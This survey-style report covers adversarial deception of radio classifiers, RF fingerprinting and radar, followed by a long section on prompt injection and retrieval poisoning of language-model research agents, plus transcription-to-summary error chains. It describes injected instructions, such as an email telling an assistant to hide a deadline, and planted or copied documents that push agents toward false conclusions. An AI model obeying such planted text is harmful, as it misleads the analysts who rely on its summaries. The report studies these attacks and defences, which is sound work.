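An eavesdropper also has to cut the recording into short windows for the classifier, and the deceiver doesn't know where each window begins. In one simulation by Flowers and colleagues, starting the window four samples (half a symbol) later raised the classifier's accuracy by 20 percent. A universal waveform like the one Sadeghi and Larsson computed should be less sensitive to where the window begins.

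Distance and reflections cause more trouble if the waveform comes from a separate transmitter, such as a jammer protecting several radios, because the signal and the waveform then travel along different paths and their phases shift by different amounts. For a small waveform that follows the gradient, the rise in the loss is proportional to cos φ, where φ is the unplanned phase difference between the two. The attack has its full effect when φ is zero and no effect when φ is a quarter of a cycle. At half a cycle, it pushes the classifier towards the correct answer. A sender that adds the waveform to its own signal avoids this problem, because both travel together.

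In simulations reported in Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, a low-power attack that ignored the signal's path to the receiver left the classifier's accuracy almost unchanged. An attack calculated for the exact path to one receiver worked there but had no effect on a receiver in another location. A single transmission could fool both receivers, but only if it was calculated with exact knowledge of both paths.

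Intelligence services don't disclose where their receivers are, so a deceiver may not know the exact path its signal will take to reach them. Kim and colleagues also tested a deceiver who knew only how such paths typically behave, and the attack remained partly effective. When the deceiver also had to develop the attack on a network built differently from the target, the attack did about as well at high power as the one that ignored the path.

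### Obscuring an individual transmitter

Attacks on software that identifies individual devices need much less power, presumably because the flaws that distinguish the devices are faint. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, recorded ten LoRa transmitters (cheap long-range radios for sensors) in an office. Their classifier identified the right device 97.6 percent of the time. Adding a pattern with a thousandth of the signal's power cut this to 5.2 percent.

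Making the classifier attribute packets to a chosen device was harder. At that power, it did so for 21 percent of the packets, and the deceiver needed nearly a third of the signal's power to reach 99 percent.

These figures assume full knowledge of the classifier. In a more realistic test, Ma and colleagues developed a universal pattern on other devices and networks. They applied it only after the start of each packet, since a deceiver must first detect the packet. With about a sixtieth of the signal's power, the pattern caused errors in 81.7 percent of packets, while equally strong noise caused errors in 0.4 percent.

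However, they added the pattern to a processed spectrogram, a picture of the signal's frequencies over time, not to the radio wave itself. A deceiver can only transmit waves, and the processing that turns a wave into a spectrogram may not preserve the pattern. The 81.7 percent figure therefore measures how sensitive the classifier is, not how often a transmitter in the field could fool it.

Satellite operators can also use such fingerprints, which come from hardware flaws, to check that a message came from their satellite. This is useful for older satellites, which often send messages without cryptographic protection. In *SATversary*, Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) attacked a system that does this for the Iridium communication satellites. They set it to accept 95 percent of genuine messages, then used full knowledge of the model to compute an interfering signal. The signal made the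 system reject half the genuine messages with between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the satellite's received power. In earlier work, ordinary noise had needed about half the satellite's power.

### Disguising radar jamming

A jammer can record a radar's pulse and send back several delayed copies, which appear on the radar as extra aircraft. Some radars may soon use neural networks to recognise the type of jamming. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study from China's National University of Defense Technology, describes how to compute a waveform that makes such a network mislabel the jamming.

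The false aircraft must still appear on the radar after the waveform is added. A radar compares what it receives with a copy of its own pulse at every possible delay, a step called matched filtering. A returned copy of the pulse produces a tall spike, while an unrelated waveform spreads out into a low background. In simulation, the added waveform left the spikes at full height and raised the background too little to set off the radar's alarm.

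Xing and colleagues averaged over random distortions when calculating the waveform, as researchers do with patches for car roofs, so that it would withstand errors in timing, phase and noise. They also cut the signal into segments and optimised each separately, so that the attack would depend less on how one network processes a long sequence. They built nine networks and tested attacks developed on each against the other eight. The average success rate was about 10 percent higher than with the best earlier method.

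A radar might be able to disguise its type in a similar way. It would have an advantage over a communications radio, because it has an exact record of the altered pulse it sent and can adjust its matched filter to fit.

### Replaying a signal and imitating an emitter

Adding a waveform to a real transmission changes how software classifies it. A deceiver can also try to make a false transmission pass for someone else's. The simplest way is to record the other emitter and play the recording back. This reproduces the message perfectly, but the replaying transmitter adds its own flaws to the recorded ones.

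Smailes and colleagues measured how well the Iridium system detected replayed messages. They used the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine messages rejected equals the share of false messages accepted. Random guessing gives 50 percent. They sent recordings from one radio to another, both by cable alone and through a device that imitates the distortions of a wireless path. They then trained a neural network to alter each recording before replay to cancel the replaying radio's flaws.

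| Path between the radios | Equal error rate, plain replay | Equal error rate, corrected replay |
|---|---|---|
| Cable only | 39% | 42% |
| Clear rural path | 26% | 40% |
| City, no direct line of sight | 26% | 27% |

The correction helped most on the clear rural path. In the simulated city, reflections distorted the signal so much that the correction was almost useless. Plain replay did fairly well everywhere, more because the fingerprinting system was weak than because the attack was skillful.

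Replay limits the deceiver to messages that someone has already sent. Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026) removed that limit in *Replicating the Signature* by copying the transmitter's flaws without the message. They trained a network to estimate eight flaws from a Bluetooth recording, including the oscillator's error and the imbalance between the I and Q values. A second program then generated a signal with those flaws and any message the deceiver chose. To train the network without knowing the flaws' true values, they adjusted it until the regenerated signal matched the recording.

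When the imitations were fed directly to a classifier trained on 12 devices, it attributed more than 97 percent of them to the intended device. With 31 devices, the figure fell to between 40 and 50 percent because more devices had similar flaws. Adding a computed waveform instead succeeded about 63 percent of the time with 12 devices, but it required full access to the classifier and corrupted almost 15 percent of the message.

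Albousayri and Hamdaoui also transmitted the imitations through the air, at distances of 1.5 and 7 metres and around a metal sheet. They first measured and subtracted their own transmitter's flaws, including a frequency error of about 870 hertz. This raised success by up to 20 percent, nearly to the level of direct input, though weaker signals still worked less well.

Their classifier had no "none of these" option, so it would identify even random noise as a device it knew, which makes deception easier. But an imitator needs a recording of the target, so it cannot prepare to copy an emitter that stays silent until a war begins. False ship-tracking signals need no recording because the message itself contains the false identity.

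### What a human analyst would notice

These experiments tested software, so any conclusions about human analysts are inferences. An added waveform probably would not fool a careful analyst about modulation for long. With a good enough recording, the analyst's equipment can read any message that the intended recipient can still read, and the analyst can try different modulations until one gives clean points. In a BPSK example by Flowers and colleagues, the classifier mistook the signal for a closely related modulation, which would shorten the analyst's search.

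Imitation is more likely to deceive a human analyst, because it reproduces the oscillator error and imbalance that the analyst would measure by hand. A replay could also convince someone who listens to the content, at least until it repeats itself or refers to something out of date. Precise measurements might reveal the second transmitter's flaws, and a bearing on the signal might show that it came from the wrong place.

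### Simulated and real transmissions

Only one of these experiments sent its attack through the open air.

| Experiment | Signals | How the attack reached the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Larsson | Synthetic | Added in software |
| Flowers and colleagues | Synthetic | Simulated noise, timing and frequency errors |
| Kim and colleagues | Synthetic | Simulated radio paths |
| Ma and colleagues | Recorded from LoRa devices | Added in software after processing |
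| Smailes and colleagues | Recorded from Iridium satellites | Interference computed offline; replays sent by cable, partly through a path emulator |
| Xing and colleagues | Simulated radar jamming | Simulated distortions |
| Albousayri and Hamdaoui | Recorded from Bluetooth devices | Direct input, cable, and air over up to 7 metres |

The strongest real-world evidence therefore concerns imitation, and it comes from small Bluetooth boards in a laboratory. A military receiver might be many kilometres away, and both it and the emitter might be moving. Success at low power in simulation is weak evidence that a deceiver could control the phase of a waveform at such a receiver.

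### Defences and what they cost

Kim and colleagues trained their classifier on extra copies of each signal with random noise added. A little noise made the classifier more accurate at every attack strength they tested, partly because the original training set was small for the size of the network. More noise protected it better against strong attacks but made it less accurate under weak ones. The extra copies also slowed training.

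They also used noise when classifying a signal, making 20 noisy copies and counting the labels the classifier gave them. In one case, 14 copies got the correct label and six got the label the deceiver wanted. The classifier declined to answer because the 95 percent confidence requirement meant that at least 15 of the 20 copies had to get the same label. In *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) also let a classifier reject suspicious signals, and report significantly higher accuracy under attack than without the defence. Someone still has to examine the rejected signals, so a deceiver who can't cause wrong labels may still take up analysts' time.

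Shorter windows give the deceiver fewer samples to alter. When Flowers and colleagues compared windows of 128, 256 and 512 samples, the longest was the most accurate without an attack and the least accurate under a strong one. A defender who shortens the window therefore gives up some accuracy in normal use for better protection against strong attacks.

A different choice of input may make a classifier harder to fool without making it less accurate. Albousayri and Hamdaoui gave the classifier the change in phase from one sample to the next instead of the raw I/Q values. Of the versions they tested, this one was the most accurate when the location or channel changed, and the hardest to fool by imitation. Some of that resistance may disappear if the deceiver knows which input the classifier uses, because the attackers in the tests had refined their signals on a classifier that used raw values.

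Smailes and colleagues also used their attack to build a defence against replays. While one network learned to correct the recordings, another learned to tell them from genuine messages. The second network detected plain replays with an equal error rate of 0.4 percent, even after the team exchanged the radios. A deceiver could train a new correcting network against this detector. Even without an attack, analysts would have to deal with false alarms. The Iridium data set contains 1.7 million messages from 40 days, and at that error rate the detector would wrongly flag about 170 genuine messages a day.

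## Text written to distort what machines retrieve and summarise

Once software has decoded a radio message, the text joins intercepted emails, captured files and news reports in an archive too large for anyone to read. An analyst who wants to know where a brigade has gone may therefore start with a summary written by a language model. Anyone who wrote a document in the archive can try to distort that summary.

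The most direct method is prompt injection, in which a document contains hidden text that a language model treats as an instruction. A deceiver can also write a passage so that the software retrieves it for a particular question. Even ordinary prose may be enough if its position, repetition and the apparent agreement of other sources make a false claim look well supported.

### From the document to the summary

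Most systems that answer questions from an archive use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They search for passages relevant to the question and give them to the language model together with the question. Typically, the software turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, q and p, that roughly represent their meaning. It then picks the passages with the highest

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

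This value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It measures only resemblance, so a false passage can resemble a question as closely as a true one.

Research agents split a question into several searches, read the results, search again and write a report with citations, and a deceiver can change something at every step.

| Step | What the software does | What the deceiver can change |
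|---|---|---|
| Search | Finds documents that match the query | Which documents exist and which words they contain |
| Ranking | Orders them by estimated relevance | How closely they match likely questions, and which sites carry them |
| Retrieval | Takes a short extract, or cuts documents into pieces and keeps a few | Where in the document the false text stands |
| Summary | Combines the pieces into an answer | What the text claims or orders, how often, and under how many names |

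A false document's rank in search results seems to matter less than one might expect. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, planted false documents among the search results of two open-source research agents, each running on three different language models. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 66 percent of reports when the documents appeared at the front of the results and in 65 percent when they appeared at the back. Position inside a document can matter more, because some agents keep only the first part of what they retrieve.

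### Instructions hidden in documents

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker could remotely control an application built on a language model by placing instructions in text the application was likely to retrieve. They demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The weakness arises because a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. The model has no built-in distinction between the analyst's request and a sentence in a captured email.

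The most useful instruction for a deceiver may be one to leave something out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that included such a case. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a planted marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary. If the attack works, the user receives a summary that looks ordinary but doesn't mention the deadline.

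The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and about 3 percent of the attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike someone attacking a classified system, participants could see the conversation up to that point, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could try again after each failure.

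Newer models resist prompt injection better. No attack worked against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded after 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5 percent of the time against Opus 4.8. Anthropic, which makes both models, describes its later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external test of this kind.

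The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and 78.6 percent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, 16 would have been enough for a 95 percent success rate. Some attacks therefore probably succeed quickly while others hardly ever do, which favours a deceiver who can plant many different documents.

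Prompt injections already appear on the open web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google found 32 percent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, though neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Google had to discard many false alarms because articles about prompt injection contain examples of it.

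A person who reads such an instruction in a document will usually recognise it at once. Some attackers therefore hide it in a page's metadata or code comments, which browsers don't display, but anyone who inspects the file will find clear evidence of an attempt to deceive.

### Passages built for a chosen question

A passage can mislead a model without giving it instructions. It has to resemble the expected question closely enough for the software to retrieve it, and state the false answer clearly enough for the model to repeat it. An early experiment, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), added five such texts per question to a collection of millions and got the model to give the attacker's chosen answer 90 percent of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduced the number of texts to one per question.

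Both attacks require the deceiver to get text into the collection. That would be difficult with a company's private database, but an intelligence agency deliberately collects what its opponents write. The harder task is to guess what the analyst will ask.

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source research agents. The agents kept retrieving the same few pages that anyone can edit or comment on, mostly Reddit threads, so an attacker needs to predict only the topic, not the exact question. Without altering the live web, the researchers intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the extract from one such page.

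One agent, Co-STORM, retrieved the altered page in 60.6 percent of runs. When it did, its report mentioned the invented name about half the time, so the attack succeeded in 30.7 percent of all runs. Across the three agents, between 38 and 51 percent of reports mentioned the name after the page was retrieved. The rate also varied by subject. Once an agent had retrieved the page, an invented roadside-assistance firm appeared in at least two thirds of reports, and an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30 percent.

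All three agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so current systems may do better. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test commercial agents without planting text on the real web, but they counted how often those agents cited pages written by users. Such pages made up 12.1 percent of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and only 0.4 percent of those from OpenAI's equivalent. Excluding these pages stops the attack but makes the reports worse. An intelligence service would lose even more by excluding them, since a resident's post may be the only account of a convoy passing through a village.

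Someone reading the whole thread would find one sentence at the end about a firm that nobody else mentions, but the agent's report lists that firm alongside real ones, with its own citation.

### Prose that looks well supported

Zhu and colleagues gave their agents 100 research tasks and wrote documents supporting a false conclusion for each. No report reached the false conclusion without these documents, but an average of 54.7 percent did when a single one was added. In a comparison of styles with three planted documents, those that looked like scientific papers succeeded in 61 percent of reports and those that looked like social media posts in 37.5 percent.

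Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five language models all classified as misleading when asked directly. Three of those models also ran the agents, so the same model could identify a document as misleading when checking it alone and still adopt its conclusion in a long report.

The timing of the false evidence mattered more than its style. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5 percent of reports when the false documents were present from the start, and in 85.5 percent when they arrived just before the final report was written. A deceiver can seldom control this timing, but a system that adds the latest news to nearly finished reports creates an opportunity for late false evidence every day.

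*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied how well supported a false claim looked, while keeping the claim and the number of planted pages constant. Ten agents answered 120 shopping questions with pages about invented brands among the sources. At the first level the pages only asserted the claim, at the second they worked it into guides and reviews, and at the third they added ratings, certificates and test reports. When Claude Opus 4.8 had seen a planted page, it recommended the invented brand in 30 percent of cases at the first level, 39 percent at the second and 52 percent at the third. Some other models showed no steady rise, but on average the agents became much worse at recognising the evidence as unreliable.

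Repeating a claim can make a language model favour it over one from a more reputable source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting tables of facts about invented people, places and organisations. The models generally favoured a government source over a newspaper, and a newspaper over an individual. But when a social media user's table appeared twice, every model favoured it over the government's, even though both copies carried the same user's name. Putting two users' names above a single copy did not reverse the preference for the government's table.

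### Five reports, one of them planted

Suppose an analyst asks where a brigade has gone, and the software retrieves five reports, all invented here:

1. A local newspaper describes the brigade's tanks on the northern road on Tuesday.
2. A baker in a northern town posts that soldiers from the brigade bought all the bread on Wednesday.
3. A railway notice announces delays without giving a reason.
4. A regional website reports higher fuel prices.
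5. A news site, citing unnamed officials, states that the brigade reached a southern port on Wednesday. The deceiver planted this one.

A reasonable summary would be: "Two local reports place the brigade in the north. One report, citing unnamed officials, places it in the south." The deceiver now publishes the fifth report word for word under three names instead of one. Three of the seven reports then place the brigade in the south and two in the north, so a model that counts reports may write: "Most reports place the brigade at the southern port, although two mention the north."

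The size of the error can be calculated. Assume that north and south are equally likely at first, and that each relevant report is three times as likely to appear if its claim is true as if it is false. If N independent reports point north and S point south, the odds in favour of north are

3^(N − S)

The original five reports give odds of 3 to 1 for north, or 75 percent. Counting the copies as independent reports changes the odds to 1 to 3, or 25 percent. The correct figure is still 75 percent, because the deceiver would have published the copies whether or not the brigade was there.

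A careful reader would notice that the three reports have identical wording and cite the same unnamed officials, and would ask how any of these sites could know. The baker's post gives a day, a place and a detail that a witness would remember. Repetition also influences people. Schuster and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which hearing a statement again made people rate it as more accurate, even when it came from a source they had reason to distrust.

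*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested the effect of copies with 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models had no prior knowledge to rely on. Each model had to answer "true" or "false", and the table gives the share of claims that each one rated true.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
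| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, three outlets, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

The two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, responded strongly to three outlet names. This seems to contradict Schuster and colleagues, who also tested the small Llama model and found that repetition worked without a second name. But their models had to choose between two conflicting answers, while the models here could reject the claim. Copying made no statistically significant difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but different wordings, which a deceiver could produce with any language model, persuaded it every time.

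More copies don't always make a model more likely to accept a claim. The two smaller models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. The open-source agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment adopted the false conclusion only slightly more often with three documents than with one. A single document was often enough in that experiment, as it was with Gemini 2.5 Flash here. But Gemini Deep Research's rate rose from 27 percent with one document to 54 percent with three.

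### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence language models with bulk publishing is by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, report that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, aimed more at chatbots than at readers. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab reports finding some of the network's content in a public web archive that developers use to train models. Chatbots that search the web can also retrieve the articles without having been trained on them.

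NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories from a Russian network. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33.5 percent of answers, debunked them in 48.2 percent and were inconclusive in 18.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, obtained very different results seven weeks later. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each question four times in both Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8 percent) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the citation to support the false claim.

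The choice of questions explains part of the gap. Five of the 13 came from NewsGuard, five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia, and three concerned well-known falsehoods that major news outlets had debunked. The obscure questions produced 20 of the Pravda citations, or one in eight answers, NewsGuard's produced the other 14, and the well-known falsehoods produced none. The topic mattered even among NewsGuard's questions, since the one about whether Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social drew no Pravda citation, according to the appendix by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*.

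Alyukov and colleagues attribute the pattern to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little, so searches return whatever exists. They also criticise NewsGuard for writing questions designed to get past safety filters, for not publishing all of them, and for counting claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. The last criticism seems to conflict with the published breakdown, which counts debunked claims separately. Differences between chatbots may explain some of the remaining gap. Gemini gave about two thirds of the answers that supported false claims, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Microsoft's Copilot.

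The low figures are good evidence that ordinary users seldom encounter this material, but weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because manipulators can exploit data voids. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting these gaps. According to Bi and colleagues, a televised Chinese investigation in March 2026 showed how easily this can work. The investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published false reviews of it, and several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations.

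Intelligence analysts work in data voids much of the time. They ask which unit guards a depot or who runs a small company, and often only a handful of documents mention the subject. The narrow questions were an artificial test for chatbots, but they are much closer to an analyst's normal work.

### Defences and what they miss

Programmers stopped a similar attack on databases by marking user input so that the database can never run it as a command. The NCSC warns that language models may never have an equally complete fix. The Record reports that the NCSC advises managing the remaining risk through careful design, which may mean limiting what a system is allowed to do. A summariser that can't change the mailbox can't mark an email as read, but it can still leave the email out of its summary. Separating instructions from data would also not protect against the planted report about the brigade,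 because that report contains no instructions.

Tracing claims to their sources helps more with false reports. When Bi and colleagues told their agents to be cautious, the share of cases where an agent found independent evidence about the brand rose from about 2 to 17 percent. Claude Opus 4.8's recommendations of the best-supported invented brands fell from 52 to 33 percent, but GPT-5.6's only fell from 47 to 43 percent. Zhu and colleagues had a second agent check each claim in the finished report, which lowered the rate of false conclusions from 60–76 percent to 20–58 percent, depending on the model. The second agent searched the same sources as the first, so it could find the planted documents again and treat them as confirmation.

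A correct citation shows where a claim came from, not whether it is true. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses the term "citation laundering" for cases where an authoritative-looking report cites planted material. If one agency produces such a report and another agency's software retrieves it, the claim appears to come from the first agency.

Schuster and colleagues trained one small model to give the same answer with and without repetition. This training, combined with a prompt about source credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent, but they tested it only on simple tables.

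Metales and colleagues instead removed copies before they reached the model. Copying alone does not indicate deception, since at least 18.9 percent of the 200,000 news articles they examined closely matched an article from another outlet, mostly because of news agencies and shared ownership. Their first detector, which compared short runs of words, caught 92 percent of lightly edited copies but none of the 600 articles that language models had reworded.

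Their second detector compares names, numbers, dates and quotations, which usually survive rewording. If E(o) is the set of such items in the earlier report and E(r) the set in the later one, the novelty of the later report is

N = |E(r) \ E(o)| / |E(r)|

which is the share of its items that the earlier report lacks. A report with ten items, two of them new, has a novelty of 0.2. Anything below 0.4 counts as a copy. This caught 91 percent of the articles reworded by one model and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it recognised only 17 percent of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

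Both detectors were run on about 15,000 real articles with inserted claims, and phi4 received one report from each group of copies. Without this filtering, phi4 had accepted between 57 and 67 percent of false claims. That share fell to 9 percent for plain copies, 14 percent for reworded copies and 34 percent for reworded copies with invented details. The share of true claims it accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 10 points for Llama 3.2.

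Counting origins without a model to judge the claims works badly. In a simulation where the deceiver published ten copies of each false claim, a rule that required two separate origins still admitted 57 percent of the false claims. The copy detector missed each copy with a probability of 8 percent, and only one of the ten had to pass as a new source (1 − 0.92^10 = 0.57). The rule also rejected every true claim that had only one source. When two simulated outlets agreed on a lie without copying each other, there were no copies to remove, and phi4 accepted 60 percent of the lies with or without the defence.

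## How errors grow from speech recognition to translation to summary

A telephone call in a foreign language passes through several programs before it enters an archive. One transcribes the speech, another translates the transcript, a third picks out names and places, and a fourth writes a summary. A wrong word in the transcript can carry through the later steps and appear as fact in the summary the analyst reads.

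### One sentence, four programs

In this invented example, a caller on a noisy line says in Pashto, a language with little training data, "Rahim will take the sheep to Sarobi on Thursday if the road is open." The transcriber gives the name "Karim" a probability of 0.50 and "Rahim" 0.40.

| Stage | Output | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | The Pashto sentence, with "Karim" | The 40 percent chance that the name was Rahim |
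| Translation | "Karim will take the sheep to Sarobi on Thursday if the road is open." | The score of 0.50, because the translator accepts only plain text |
| Names and places | Person: Karim. Place: Sarobi. Date: Thursday | The condition about the road |
| Summary | "Karim will be in Sarobi on Thursday." | The sheep, and any hint that this was only a plan |

If the agency's database already contains a smuggler called Karim, the software may attach his record to the call. Nothing in the English looks wrong, since Karim is a real name, spelled correctly. A linguist might mishear the name too, but could write "Karim or Rahim".

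### How often a name survives

Suppose a name survives transcription with probability 0.90, translation with 0.92, extraction with 0.90 and summary with 0.80. The chance that it reaches the reader is

0.90 × 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.60

No stage looks bad by itself, but the chain loses or changes four names in ten. If an attack on the audio cuts the share of names the first program gets right to 0.30, about 0.20 come through the whole chain correctly, even though the other three programs work as before. The combined figure doesn't separate lost names from changed ones. The defender loses a lead when a name is missing, but may put a stranger under surveillance when a name is wrong.

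The multiplication is exact only if each figure describes names that survived all the earlier stages. Engineers usually test each program separately on clean input, so the estimate is unreliable. A transcript with the right name may still have errors in the surrounding words, which make translation harder. If these errors lower the translation figure to 0.75, only 49 percent of names reach the reader. Noise that hides a name would also garble the words around it, so 20 percent is probably too high for that kind of attack.

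The estimate can also be too low. Suppose half the names are common, with survival figures of 0.98, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95, and half are rare, with 0.82, 0.85, 0.82 and 0.65. The averages are the same as before, but 64 percent of names now survive, because the failures fall repeatedly on the same rare names. Common names survive 90 percent of the time and rare ones 37 percent, so an agency looking for someone with an unusual name would miss it more often than not.

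A later stage may repair a name. If a list of known names restored a third of those lost in transcription, the share of names that survive the attack would rise from 20 to 35 percent. *OSynth* (2026), an evaluation of meeting software, gives some support for this. Names, numbers and technical terms made up about two thirds of the transcription errors it examined, and a list of the workplace's own terms recovered some names but helped less with numbers.

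### What real chains lose

The closest public counterpart to this chain is MATERIAL, a 47-month programme that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, launched in October 2017. An analyst types a query in English and receives English summaries of relevant speech and text in languages such as Pashto, Somali and Georgian (IARPA, *MATERIAL*, 2022). *Corpora for Cross-Language Information Retrieval in Six Less-Resourced Languages* (Zavorin, Bills and colleagues, 2020) reports that the training material for each of the first six languages included 800,000 words of translated news and between 77 and 180 hours of telephone speech. The test designers deliberately put names into some queries, because names are often missing from a program's vocabulary. They also scored the whole system, since good transcription and translation scores don't guarantee that it finds the right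 documents.

The score for a query is

1 − (p_miss + β × p_fa)

where p_miss is the share of relevant documents the system misses and p_fa the share of irrelevant ones it returns. β sets the cost of a false alarm and was 40 in the final phase. A system that misses 20 percent of the relevant documents and returns 0.1 percent of the others scores 0.76. Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ranked Lists*, report final-phase results for three teams in Farsi, Kazakh and Georgian. Every team did worse on speech than on text in every language, by between 0.04 and 0.17. The recordings and the texts were different documents, so transcription errors may not explain the whole gap.

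*SAUCE* (Sung, Kandula and colleagues, 2026) tracked the losses through each stage. The team at BBN, one of MATERIAL's contractors, transcribed telephone conversations in four languages with OpenAI's Whisper, translated the transcripts with another open model, and had GPT-4o write 200-word summaries. Coverage is the share of a conversation's important facts that appear in the summary. Faithfulness is the share of the summary's facts that the conversation supports. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken.

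| Language | Word error rate | Coverage, human translation | Coverage, machine translation | Coverage, machine transcription and translation | Faithfulness, first and last version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 50% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 98%, 95% |
| Mandarin | 34% | 40% | 36% | 35% | 97%, 93% |
| Russian | 34% | 50% | 43% | 37% | 94%, 92% |
| Spanish | 23% | 40% | 34% | 28% | 94%, 92% |

Coverage fell by 13 to 40 percent in the figures Sung and colleagues report, although they write that it nearly halved. Faithfulness hardly changed, because GPT-4o wrote vaguer sentences when its input was garbled. An analyst would receive a smooth, mostly accurate summary with no sign that the chain had lost a third of the facts.

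The faithfulness figures are probably too high as well. In a separate test, the program that checked whether a conversation supported a statement wrongly accepted about 60 percent of unsupported statements, although some of the test's labels were doubtful. Most of its mistakes involved verb tense or who was speaking. An intelligence report with such errors could say that a caller had bought explosives when he was only planning to, or attribute one caller's words to the other.

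One Spanish call shows such changes. In the summary of the human translation, a relative called Ernesto has bought a car and is learning to drive. In the summary produced after machine transcription and translation, he is only planning to buy one. Another relative, Carlos, receives no help during a visit in the first summary, but shows a lack of interest in the second. Coverage of the call fell from 60 to 20 percent, while faithfulness fell only from 94 to 84 percent.

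When software searches using transcribed speech, most of the failures caused by transcription involve a mistranscribed name. Bao (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, had synthetic voices with four accents read English questions, transcribed the speech with Whisper, and passed the transcripts to four question-answering systems. On the benchmark with the most names, a mistranscribed name appeared in 87 to 96 percent of the cases where transcription turned a right answer into a wrong one. On the other two benchmarks, the share was between 54 and 82 percent.

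More elaborate systems lost more accuracy. With the accent that caused the most errors, the score for matching the correct answer fell from 0.47 to 0.33 for the simplest system, which searched once, and from 0.65 to 0.45 for the most elaborate, which searched repeatedly and linked documents through shared names. The most elaborate system was still more accurate, but repeated searching could compound an error in a name. When Whisper turned the film title *Hanuman Patal Vijay* into "Honourable Peter Vijay", a system that searched once through linked names found part of the answer from the surviving word "Vijay". The repeated search converged on "Honourable Peter Vijay" and missed that part too.

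These voices were synthetic, but real speech was no easier. Whisper got at least one name wrong in 51.8 percent of the recordings of Nigerian-accented English that contained names, even though English is the language with the most training data.

Ordinary words can matter just as much. In *VākQA* (2026), a test of spoken questions in Telugu, the transcriber replaced the word for ringworm with an unrelated word that sounded similar, and the answer changed from "fungus" to "heat". *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026) found that a single wrong character could change the meaning of a Korean question. Word error rate gives such a mistake the same weight as a missing "um".

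### Sentences that nobody spoke

Speech recognition systems also invent text. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings of American interviews through Whisper in spring 2023. They found invented phrases or sentences in 1.4 percent of the transcripts and classed 38 percent of these inventions as harmful, including made-up names, relationships and acts of violence. One speaker mentioned being taken care of by three men. The transcript added that two of them were called Mike and Coleman and that the speaker had been able to "command the inmates".

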